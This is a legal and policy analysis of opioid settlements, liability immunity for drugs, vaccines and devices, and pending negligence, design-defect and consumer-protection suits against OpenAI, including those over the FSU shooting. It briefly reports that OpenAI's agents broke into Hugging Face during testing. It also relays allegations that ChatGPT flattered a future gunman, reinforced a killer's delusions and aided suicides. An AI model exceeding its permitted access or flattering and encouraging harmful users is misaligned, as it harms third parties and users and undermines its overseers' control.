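Opioid companies won their most important public nuisance appeals and still agreed to pay more than $50 billion. Congress never gave them anything like the PLCAA, but some had partial protection against lawsuits or action by their regulator. There is little evidence on how that protection affected their spending on safety. Economists know more about how legal protection affected vaccine and medical device makers, which gained it on known dates.

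### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

A 1995 Michigan law barred product liability suits over any drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, if the drug and its label matched what the agency approved. A company lost this protection if it had bribed an FDA official, or had deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the agency to deny or withdraw the drug's approval. No other state gave drug companies such a complete defense, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff.

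The law also blocked suits that did not look like product liability cases. In 2011 the state accused Merck of defrauding Michigan's Medicaid program over Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks, and tried to recover $20 million. An appeals court held that the immunity law barred the suit. In 2020 a state judge dismissed the attorney general's negligence and nuisance claims against opioid distributors for the same reason. That year Monroe County lost its claims over opioid marketing, including one for fraud. Some Michigan residents sued in other states, but the immunity barred their claims there too.

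Michigan's repeal of the immunity took effect on February 13, 2024, and applies only to injuries after that date. Drug companies there are still presumed not liable unless a plaintiff rebuts the presumption, and damages for pain and suffering are still capped, according to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* (2024).

Senate staff thought repealing Michigan's immunity law might change how companies market drugs but said nobody could determine the effect. Michigan has about 3% of the country's population, and a manufacturer sells the same pill with the same label in every state, so immunity in one state gave it little reason to test less. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla et al., 2014) argues that liability aimed at a national manufacturer can have unintended effects on safety when local firms distribute the product. The Michigan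 law probably affected who received compensation more than how safe the drugs were. Even that effect was limited for opioids, because Michigan joined the national settlement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson and was due nearly $800 million from it.

### Generic drugs and *PLIVA v. Mensing*

In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court protected generic drug makers in every state. Two patients had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, and developed tardive dyskinesia, an often irreversible loss of control over certain muscles, usually in the face. Its label did not carry the strongest kind of warning about this risk until 2009, after both patients had fallen ill, according to *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation*.

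Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. Bexis, a defense lawyer who blogs about drug litigation, explains that the generic makers could not have strengthened the warning without the FDA's approval, so the Court held that federal law preempted the claim that they should have. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had allowed a similar claim against a brand-name maker. A patient's right to sue therefore came to depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name or the generic version.

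Most opioid pills sold in the United States were generics, but *Mensing* did little to stop the government suits. Cities and states accused manufacturers of misleading doctors and ignoring suspicious orders, conduct the companies could have avoided without changing a label.

In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would have exposed them to these suits again. The agency said that *Mensing* "alters the incentives" for them to monitor safety and keep labels accurate, as quoted in National Law Review. The generic makers' trade group took offense at that claim and predicted that the rule would drive companies out of business, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug and device regulation. The FDA dropped the proposal five years later. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018) reports that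 most economic objections concerned lawsuits, although critics also feared that versions of the same drug would carry different warnings.

The present system's weakness is clearest when the brand-name maker stops selling a drug. Generic makers can still ask the FDA to approve a new warning, but they have less reason to look for the evidence. The FDA estimated that brand-name makers had discontinued 1,170 of about 5,600 drugs on which generics are based, or about 21%, for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, RAPS reported. Zieve, testifying for the consumer group Public Citizen, cited an industry figure that 45% of generics had no brand-name version on the market. The two figures count different things, but by either count, many drugs no longer have a brand-name maker, the company that used to have the most to lose from an outdated warning.

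This is a sound argument about incentives, but it does not show that generic makers cut their spending on safety. A researcher could look for that effect by comparing how often generic makers requested stronger warnings before and after June 2011, using brand-name makers, whose liability the ruling did not change, as the comparison group.

### The 2016 limit on emergency suspensions

The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* gave opioid distributors some protection from the DEA. The DEA can suspend a company's registration immediately, which stops it from shipping controlled drugs while the case against it continues. Before the act, the agency had to find an "imminent danger to the public health or safety," according to National Law Review. The act requires it to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that someone will die, suffer serious harm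 or abuse a drug unless it suspends the company. When the DEA doesn't suspend a company immediately, the act also lets the company propose a plan to correct its conduct before it loses its registration.

The new test is much harder for the DEA to meet against a distributor than against a doctor who sells prescriptions for cash, because a distributor's pills pass through a pharmacy before anyone takes them. Marquette Law School quotes John Mulrooney, a DEA administrative judge, and Katherine Legel, his former clerk, as writing that Congress could hardly have found a "more effective vehicle" if it had wanted to end immediate suspensions of distributors altogether. Mulrooney's job gave him a reason to favor a strong agency, but the argument follows from the test's wording.

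The bill passed both houses without a recorded objection. The distributors' trade association had pushed for it for several years, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce, which suggests that its members considered suspension a serious threat. Once the act became controversial, 31 organizations urged Congress to keep it, arguing in a letter published by the U.S. Pain Foundation that unchecked enforcement would cut off people with chronic pain. As of September 2019, Congress had not amended the act.

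After the act, the DEA could still impose fines and use its ordinary power to revoke a registration, and states, cities and patients could still sue. The act also came too late to explain most of the conduct in the opioid suits. For example, the orders that AmerisourceBergen logged in Cabell County date from 2007 to 2011. Immediate suspensions had become much rarer before 2016, so a further fall afterward would not show what effect the act had, let alone whether distributors spent less on checking orders.

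### What happened when vaccine makers gained immunity

Vaccines offer a better test because Congress shielded their makers on a known date. Parents had sued over DTP, a combined childhood vaccine, blaming its pertussis (whooping cough) component for seizures and brain damage. After prices rose and manufacturers threatened to leave the market, Congress created a compensation program that began on October 1, 1988. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Families must apply to the program before they can sue, and those who reject its decision can still go to court, but with fewer legal arguments.

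In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) compared DTP with a vaccine that lacked the pertussis part and drew few lawsuits. In 1975 the two cost 76 and 74 cents a dose. At the peak of the litigation in 1986, the price difference, which they attribute to liability, made up about 96% of DTP's price. Between 1988 and 1995, DTP's price before tax fell by 34%, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars, while the other vaccine's price rose slightly. Lower vaccine prices also improve safety if more children are vaccinated as a result.

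To measure safety directly, Philipson and colleagues counted reports to a national database of health problems after vaccination. The five vaccines that came out before the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and the eight newer ones averaged 9.3. Chance could explain the difference, so they concluded only that the newer vaccines did not seem less safe.

DeLong (2017), in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Vaccines licensed after Congress restricted the suits had a significantly higher rate of reported problems than older ones. DeLong attributed the difference to the change in the law, using Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into a part that their measured characteristics explain and a remainder. DeLong (2018), in *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?*, found that the stock market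 reacted more favorably to new vaccine licenses after the change. Investors evidently thought the shield was worth money, but they would probably have thought so even if it only saved companies legal costs.

Neither study shows whether the shield made vaccines less safe. Both compare vaccines for different diseases, so a difference in side effects may come from the disease or the technology. In the database that Philipson and colleagues used, a report doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the problem. They also divided the reports by the number of children of the recommended age, vaccinated or not, so their "doses" are an estimate.

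### When a regulator can replace lawsuits

Philipson and colleagues' economic model explains why immunity might be harmless for vaccines and harmful elsewhere. The effect depends on whether the regulator demands more safety than lawsuits would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fear of lawsuits would lead a company to spend $30 million on testing a product:

| Testing the regulator requires | Spending with lawsuits | Spending with immunity |
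|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| None | $30 million | Possibly nothing |

In the first row, immunity makes the product cheaper without making it less safe. The economists think this describes drugs, because companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. The economists would keep liability for fraud and for conduct the FDA doesn't oversee. That covers much of what the opioid plaintiffs alleged, since the FDA's trials could not show how salespeople would describe a pill or whether a distributor would check its orders. Gun makers and, for most purposes, AI developers belong in the last row, though customers and reputation may still give them some reason to spend on safety.

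Research on medical devices broadly fits the model. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk categories then rose relative to low-risk ones, and that doctors changed how they used devices. Companies therefore do respond to immunity, though more approvals may mean that patients got useful devices sooner.

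Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the reverse change, in which the FDA relaxed its review of some types of device but not others. Serious problems did not increase overall, and they fell where companies faced more liability. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits can partly substitute for regulation.

Lawsuits also temporarily slowed new products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass tort, typically for about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell new products in the category at issue. Its applications in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices it introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than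 earlier ones. Lower sales may account for some of that improvement, because the economists did not know how many patients used each device. But the companies also filed more patents on safety technology during the suits, a measure that doesn't depend on sales.

The FDA let some device makers report malfunctions and minor injuries to a database that it kept hidden from 1999 to 2019. The database received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made a lawsuit more likely and hidden ones did not. Plaintiffs' lawyers could not use the hidden reports until they were published.

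Liability can still reduce innovation when it falls on a supplier that earns little from a risky use, because the supplier can stop selling for that use. In an earlier study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) examined the companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. When the suppliers' risk of being sued rose sharply, innovation in implants fell, although the suppliers went on patenting plastics as before. An AI developer might likewise stop selling access to hospital software companies if the possible damages far exceeded the fees.

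### Why companies with good appeals paid anyway

The timing of the opioid settlements explains much of the apparent contradiction between the companies' legal victories and their payments. The largest defendants agreed to pay before they won:

| Companies | Maximum payment | Announced | Later rulings in their favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson | $21 billion over 18 years | July 2021 | West Virginia trial, 2022; Maryland, 2026 |
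| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | July 2021 | Oklahoma, November 2021 |
| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | About $13.8 billion | November 2022 | Ohio, 2024 |

Two other manufacturers, Teva and Allergan, agreed to pay up to $6.6 billion between them, and Purdue Pharma and its owners agreed to pay up to $7.4 billion. These agreements alone come to nearly $54 billion.

In November 2021 Johnson & Johnson won in Oklahoma's highest court and, with three other manufacturers, in a California trial. The settlement let each company withdraw if it judged that too few governments had joined, but Johnson & Johnson went ahead in February 2022. Judges in other states were still letting nuisance claims proceed, and those states' highest courts could rule differently from Oklahoma's.

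The number of plaintiffs mattered more than the strength of any one claim. Huntington and Cabell County asked for $2.5 billion, or about $25,000 for each of their roughly 100,000 residents. (The appeals court's figure of nearly 150,000 counts most of Huntington's residents twice.) At the same rate per person, a plan for the whole country would have cost about $8.3 trillion. That figure is far too high, because Cabell County was one of the worst-hit places in the country, but it shows how quickly local claims add up. If the companies expected to pay even 1% of it, they faced $83 billion in payments, well above the nearly $54 billion in these agreements. Defending more than 3,000 suits would also have been expensive.

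Test trials gave the companies a deadline for settling. In October 2019, hours before the first federal trial was due to start, the three distributors and Teva settled with two Ohio counties for about $260 million. The release of records added to the pressure to settle. That summer, after newspapers had gone to court for the data, Judge Dan Polster released DEA records that tracked 76 billion opioid pills from manufacturer to pharmacy between 2006 and 2012. Any county could now see which companies had supplied it, and company emails also became public as the suits went on.

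Insolvency gave both sides a reason to compromise. Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic opioids, went bankrupt in 2020 and agreed to pay about $1.7 billion. It went bankrupt again in 2023 and cut what it owed by $1 billion. A government that held out for a ruinous judgment might collect less than one that accepted payments over 18 years. The distributors could afford such payments. Their $21 billion averages less than $1.2 billion a year, against combined annual revenue of more than $600 billion. It is a much larger share of their profits, which are only about 1% of revenue.

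The settlements also ended most of the suits against the companies, which a verdict could not have done. Payments rose as more local governments gave up their claims, so states had a reason to persuade their cities and counties to join. At least 85% of the money from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson must go toward treating addiction and other responses to the epidemic. Under the tobacco settlement, by contrast, states could spend the money on almost anything.

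### Purdue's bankruptcy and the limits of buying peace

Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. A bankruptcy filing stops most suits against the company, and a court can approve one plan that divides its assets among everyone it owes. The Sackler family, who owned Purdue, did not file for bankruptcy. They had taken about $11 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2016, and they offered to return some of it if the court also ended the opioid suits against them. They eventually offered up to $6 billion.

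The Supreme Court rejected that arrangement 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. The Sacklers wanted the main benefit of bankruptcy without putting most of their assets into it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that victims might receive less because those who sued first could exhaust the money before others got anything.

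His fear has not been borne out so far. Under the new plan, which Judge Sean Lane approved in November 2025, the Sacklers are to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million. People who do not agree to release their claims against the family may still sue. The Supreme Court's ruling raised the family's maximum payment by about $500 million and denied them complete protection. What counts as consent is still disputed, and bankruptcy judges were still discussing the decision in 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

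### What the settlements required besides money

The three distributors agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data. Previously, a pharmacy that reached its limit with one distributor could buy more from another, and neither distributor could see the total. The distributors also had to stop shipping suspicious orders, report them to the states, and keep sales staff out of decisions about which orders were suspicious. The rule on sales staff addresses conduct like McKesson's decision to raise the limit of a pharmacy that was promoting its opioid business. An independent monitor checks the distributors' compliance.

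Johnson & Johnson, which had already stopped selling opioids in the United States, agreed to stay out of the business, stop paying other groups to promote opioids, and not lobby on them. Purdue's plan replaces the company with Knoa Pharma, a new company that the Sacklers do not own and that operates under a monitor. The plan also requires Purdue to publish more than 30 million documents, which may be useful to future plaintiffs and researchers.

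These terms changed what distributors do, since a company now breaks a binding agreement if it ships an order it has marked as suspicious. Their effect on addiction is much less clear. The opioid prescribing rate peaked in 2012 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020, before the distributors' agreement took effect. By then most overdose deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which distributors don't ship. A fall in deaths after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of the agreement's effect unless researchers could separate deaths caused by prescription pills from those caused by street drugs.

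Pharmacists and patients soon complained that the new controls blocked legitimate prescriptions. The limits applied to controlled drugs generally, so some pharmacies had trouble ordering medicines for attention disorders, anxiety and even opioid addiction. Distributors aren't allowed to tell a pharmacy exactly where its limit is, because the pharmacy could then order just below it. As a result, a pharmacist near a cancer clinic, whose patients need more opioids than most, can't tell when the next order will fail. The complaints show that a distributor under a settlement has much more to lose from shipping a bad order than from refusing a good one. It is unclear from them how many patients went without medicine, and there was a separate national shortage of attention-disorder drugs at the time.

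### Which of these pressures would reach an AI developer

At least ten states have sued OpenAI, far fewer than the thousands of cities, counties and states that sued opioid companies. Opioid addiction raised ambulance and jail costs in nearly every county, so nearly all of them had losses to claim. The attack in the hospital example harmed one hospital. If criminals used the same model against hundreds of public hospitals, or if governments blamed chatbots for widespread psychiatric harm among teenagers, the number of plaintiffs could grow much faster.

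A single developer might also be easier to sue. Opioid plaintiffs had to divide the blame among manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors, whereas a developer that hosts its model fills several of those roles. If the model is downloadable, there could be just as many plaintiffs, but the developer would hold few records of misuse for a court to publish, and no one could require it to cut off a customer.

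A large developer can pay the $40 million and treat it as a cost of doing business, as the distributors could spread billions over 18 years. Uncertainty about hundreds of similar claims would be harder to manage while it was trying to raise money or sell shares. A small developer might have nothing to pay with, so the threat of a judgment larger than its assets would have little effect on it. After *Harrington*, its investors could not use its bankruptcy to cancel claims against themselves without the victims' consent. But most of them would have a good defense anyway, because they only supplied money, unlike the family that owned and directed Purdue.

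Insurance may help developers less than they expect. In 2022 Delaware's highest court ruled that insurers did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against two Ohio counties' opioid suits, because the counties sought their own economic losses and the policies covered damages for bodily injury. Insurers might likewise not have to defend an AI developer against a state suing to recover what it spent responding to cyberattacks. Coverage for the hospital's own claim would depend on whether the developer had bought insurance for harm its customers cause through its computers. Insurers that covered that risk might require developers to review flagged accounts, which could change conduct before any court ruled.

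The clearinghouse would be the most useful of the settlement terms for AI developers to copy. If developers shared information about accounts they had closed for criminal use, the group that attacked the hospital could not just move to a competitor, and developers could no longer argue that closing an account achieves nothing. But they would also spread false alarms. If 98% of flags are mistaken, as in the earlier example, sharing every flag could shut an honest security engineer out of every major model at once without explanation, much as a pharmacist can lose access to a drug without learning the limit. Developers would need to share information only about accounts that a person had reviewed, and give customers a way to appeal.

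## The Florida State University shooting suits: design defect and negligence claims against OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee and wounded at least five other people. One victim's widow and several other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, alleging that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, talked to ChatGPT for months before the shooting. Like the hospital, the victims had no dealings with the developer until one of its users harmed them. Their case is harder than the hospital's in one respect, because the widow alleges that OpenAI's systems never flagged Ikner's conversations for anyone to review.

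### What Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT

The *Complaint* (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) brought by Vandana Joshi gives the fullest account and draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, worked for a food-service company and was at FSU on business when he died.

Ikner, an FSU student, allegedly had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, which helped him with his homework and gave him advice about girls. He told it that he was lonely and depressed, and it praised him and suggested a therapist. He also discussed Nazism, political violence and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns and asked how to use them. He asked when the student union was busiest and how many deaths would put a school shooting in the national news. Shortly before the attack, he allegedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what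 would happen to the gunman.

Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions. But the answers her lawyers quote at length are flat and factual, and none urges him to hurt anyone. Her better argument is that Ikner's questions, taken together, would have alarmed any person who read them, and that OpenAI should have built a system to detect such a pattern.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). The company has said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources and did not encourage a crime. In court, OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn.

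### The negligent-entrustment count

Joshi sued in the federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Seven of her eight counts are wholly or partly against OpenAI, and the other accuses Ikner of battery. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed in the same court, name both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, sued OpenAI in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

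Joshi's negligent-entrustment count treats ChatGPT as something dangerous that OpenAI handed to an unfit person. The Florida Supreme Court accepted such a claim over a gun in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A K-Mart clerk had sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend with it. The court held that the store could be liable to her.

Joshi must show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Ikner was dangerous. She relies on the messages he sent but does not identify any employee who read them before the attack, whereas the K-Mart clerk dealt with the drunk customer in person. If storing a message counts as knowing its contents, OpenAI knows what is in more than a billion people's conversations, and entrustment becomes a duty to search them all. New York's judges refused to impose a comparable duty on gun makers in *Hamilton*. If unread messages never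 count, OpenAI has an incentive not to read them. The opioid rule largely removed that incentive by requiring companies to monitor.

Joshi's negligence claims cover whether OpenAI should have had a better monitoring system, because that question concerns how carefully OpenAI looked, not what it knew about Ikner when it let him continue.

Her lawyers also say OpenAI had a duty to be careful in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access," but the count does not allege that OpenAI ever suspended Ikner. The facts of another shooting would better support a claim that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous. OpenAI has acknowledged that in 2025 it banned an account belonging to the person who carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that it did not tell the police at the time. But a company that has closed an account can argue that it stopped entrusting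 its product to that person, so the natural claim there would be failure to warn, which is harder to establish.

### Florida's negligence count

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts in the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) allege violations of the state's consumer-protection act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a theory that California also uses against OpenAI.

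The state's description of Ikner's chats relies heavily on Joshi's complaint, which it cites repeatedly. The two documents therefore do not independently confirm each other, and a court will want to see the chat logs.

In a short negligence count, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks, and that violence and death in Florida were the foreseeable result. The state does not allege that OpenAI should have reviewed particular accounts or called the police, which are the failures most closely connected with the FSU shooting. It also does not specify its own losses. The deaths give the victims' families a claim, but it is less obvious why they entitle the state to damages.

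Florida says OpenAI voluntarily assumed its duty "as a condition for the privilege of selling and distributing ChatGPT in Florida." This is an odd source for a duty, since the state does not license chatbots. A better source is *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which the state's highest court held that someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally has a duty to reduce that risk.

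*McCain* makes *Hamilton* a weaker precedent for OpenAI in Florida. Florida courts start with foreseeability, whereas the New York court in *Hamilton* started with the relationship between the parties. Joshi can therefore argue that OpenAI created the risk by releasing a chatbot that helps people plan violence. OpenAI would answer that the gunman created the risk and that its own conduct did not increase it.

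### Florida's design-defect count

Florida pleads both usual tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, it alleges that ordinary people would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence." The word "proactively" makes the claim easier to accept but fits the FSU chats poorly, because Ikner asked most of the questions. In the state's best example, he asked about ammunition and ChatGPT allegedly mentioned a specialized product without asking why he wanted it. The allegation is much stronger in the suicide cases that Florida also describes, in which ChatGPT allegedly volunteered help.

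Joshi instead argues that a reasonable consumer would expect ChatGPT not to guide a mass shooting and OpenAI to stop a person whose criminal intent was apparent. This expectation covers ChatGPT's answers as well as its suggestions, but she then has to prove that Ikner's intent was apparent.

Neither plaintiff has to show that the victims were OpenAI's customers. In *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), after a road grader hit a pedestrian, Florida's highest court extended strict product liability to bystanders. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), it kept the consumer-expectations test and declined to require proof of a safer alternative design. The hospital would therefore have an easier design claim in Florida than in a state that uses only the risk-benefit test.

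Florida's risk-benefit argument is very broad. The state cites warnings, including Altman's, that AI could cause human extinction, and alleges that the dangers outweigh any benefits of having a chatbot available. This is close to the argument in *Merrill* that nobody should have sold the pistol to the public. Florida has no statute barring the argument, as California did in that case, but a jury would have to weigh the dangers against the value of ChatGPT to millions of Floridians.

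The alternative designs would give the jury something narrower to consider. Joshi's are much more specific than the state's:

| Proposed alternative | Who proposes it | How it bears on Ikner |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "harm-causing features," such as excessive flattery | Both | Matters only if ChatGPT's friendliness influenced him |
| Follow the safety advice of OpenAI's scientists and keep its safety teams | Florida | Describes how to run the company, not a design |
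| Judge a user's intent and track warning signs across conversations | Joshi | The closest fit, since many of his questions look harmless alone |
| Send high-risk conversations to a human reviewer | Joshi | Helps only if the reviewer would have acted in time |
| Train the model on human feedback and test it more thoroughly | Joshi | Too general; by Florida's own account, OpenAI already used human feedback |
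| Pause a release when testing reveals a risk | Joshi | Requires proof that testing would have revealed this one |

Tracking warning signs across conversations would also affect history students, hunters and crime novelists, who ask about the same subjects. It would require OpenAI to build profiles of its users' moods and politics. Joshi's lawyers call their alternatives cost-effective but give no figures for any of them.

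### Eight states and the marketing of safety

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI's assurances of safety to parents and other customers were deceptive. As evidence, they cite the nonprofit status that OpenAI has largely abandoned, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and its rating of the app as suitable at ages 12 and 13. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during this kind of testing.

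Consumer-protection claims avoid most of the problems in the shooting suits. A state typically has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable customers, but it doesn't have to prove that they caused a particular death. It also doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

OpenAI's best defense is that many of its statements were puffery, meaning boasts too vague to mislead anyone. Courts generally excuse puffery. Of the statements Florida quotes, "Safety is core to our mission" is close to puffery, but "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is a claim about how the product works, which a state can test.

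Penalties can be large even if no customer proves an injury. Florida's act allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and the state says ChatGPT has millions of users there. The maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, but $500,000 if it counted one for each of 50 advertisements. The states can cite New Mexico, where a jury in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. Such payments punish the company and may change its marketing, but they would not compensate Chabba's family.

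### What courts have decided so far

Courts have so far decided mainly where to hear these cases. The California order of February 2026 brought the private ChatGPT suits before one judge. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The defendants had moved it to federal court even though Florida had disclaimed any federal claim. One of the state's counts does, however, use a federal children's privacy law as a measure of unfair conduct.

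That ruling matters because Florida's courts have the final word on Florida law, and the federal judge in Joshi's case must predict how they would treat a chatbot, possibly before any of them has ruled. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided OpenAI's motion to dismiss in the FSU litigation or ruled in the coordinated California cases on whether ChatGPT is a defective product.

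### Users harmed in conversation and strangers harmed by users

Most of the private suits against OpenAI concern harm to the person using ChatGPT. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death.

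Suits over a user's suicide resemble ordinary product cases. The injured person was the customer, so the developer owed him at least the care any seller owes a buyer, and a warning could have reached him. No third party's crime came between the company's conduct and the harm. The developer can still blame the user, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. That argument is weaker when the plaintiff alleges that the product contributed to the user's despair.

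The FSU suits resemble the gun cases. Ikner may have got exactly the answers he wanted, a warning on his screen would not have protected Chabba, and OpenAI can blame the person who committed the crime.

Florida says Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was conspiring against him. If a model helped create the delusion that led to a killing, the killer looks less like an independent criminal and more like another person the product harmed. Joshi's lawyers seem to want Ikner seen the same way when they allege that ChatGPT amplified his delusions. But they also allege that he planned the attack to win national attention, which makes him sound like a deliberate killer. OpenAI will quote that second allegation, though a jury could believe both.

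### The precedents on each side

| Question | For the plaintiffs | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company owe strangers a duty? | *Kitchen* (1997): a store could be liable for arming a drunk customer | *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991): a Florida psychiatrist had no duty to warn his patient's victim |
| Is it a product? | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025): a chatbot app could be one | *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991): the information in a mushroom guide that led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms was not |
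| Does the First Amendment protect it? | *Rice v. Paladin* (1997): it did not protect the publisher of a manual for hired killers | *James v. Meow Media* (2002): victims of a school shooting could not sue the makers of violent games and films |
| Does Section 230 apply? | *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024): it did not cover the platform's own recommendations | *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019): it barred design claims over a user's impersonation of his former boyfriend |
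| Did the crime break the chain of causation? | *Vining v. Avis* (1977): a jury could decide whether leaving keys in a rental car made a thief's crash foreseeable | *Colon v. Twitter* (2021): victims of the Pulse nightclub shooting in Orlando lost their suit against social media companies |

*Colon* comes from the federal appeals court that covers Florida, so the judge in Tallahassee will have to follow it or explain why this case is different. The obvious difference is that the social media companies carried other people's propaganda to a killer, whereas ChatGPT answered Ikner's own questions.

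### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it applies only to products. Joshi's lawyers note that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product, advertises it widely and supplies it in uniform copies. They also argue that it is like a physical object because it has an icon and people operate it by swiping. That argument is weak because services such as banking are also delivered through apps with icons.

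The plaintiffs' claim that every copy of ChatGPT is uniform is also hard to reconcile with their complaint that it remembered details about Ikner and adapted its answers to him. That behavior is more like a tutor's or an adviser's than a product's. OpenAI can argue that it provides a service, and that anyone harmed by a service has to prove negligence.

The plaintiffs could rely on *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in another federal district in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also held that releasing the chatbot to the public could create a foreseeable risk and therefore a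 duty, which is the reasoning in *McCain*.

On that approach, ChatGPT's failure to track warning signs or alert a reviewer could be a product defect, while its description of how to use a gun looks more like information. *Garcia* is only persuasive authority in Tallahassee, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. It was also an early decision about a child harmed in conversation with a chatbot, so the court did not have to consider a user who shot strangers.

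The social media verdict of March 2026 suggests that whether ChatGPT is legally a product may matter less than it seems. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million over harm she blamed on their platforms. The judge had earlier rejected strict product liability claims in the coordinated cases but allowed negligence claims. If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service, Joshi's and Florida's strict-liability counts would fail, but their negligence claims could continue. The verdict again concerned harm to a user, so it helps the coordinated California plaintiffs more than the FSU victims.

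The product argument is stronger for a downloadable model, because the developer releases identical copies that behave as it trained them. But courts in different states may disagree on whether a file of numbers without physical form can be a product.

### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits a court's power to award damages for speech as well as a legislature's power to ban it. Joshi has told the court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output.

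OpenAI's case is fairly strong where Joshi objects to the information itself. A library does not become liable because a murderer read about firearms there, and penalizing accurate answers would lead developers to refuse many lawful questions. *Rice v. Paladin* does not help her much, because the publisher there had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use its manual, and nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted Ikner to attack anyone.

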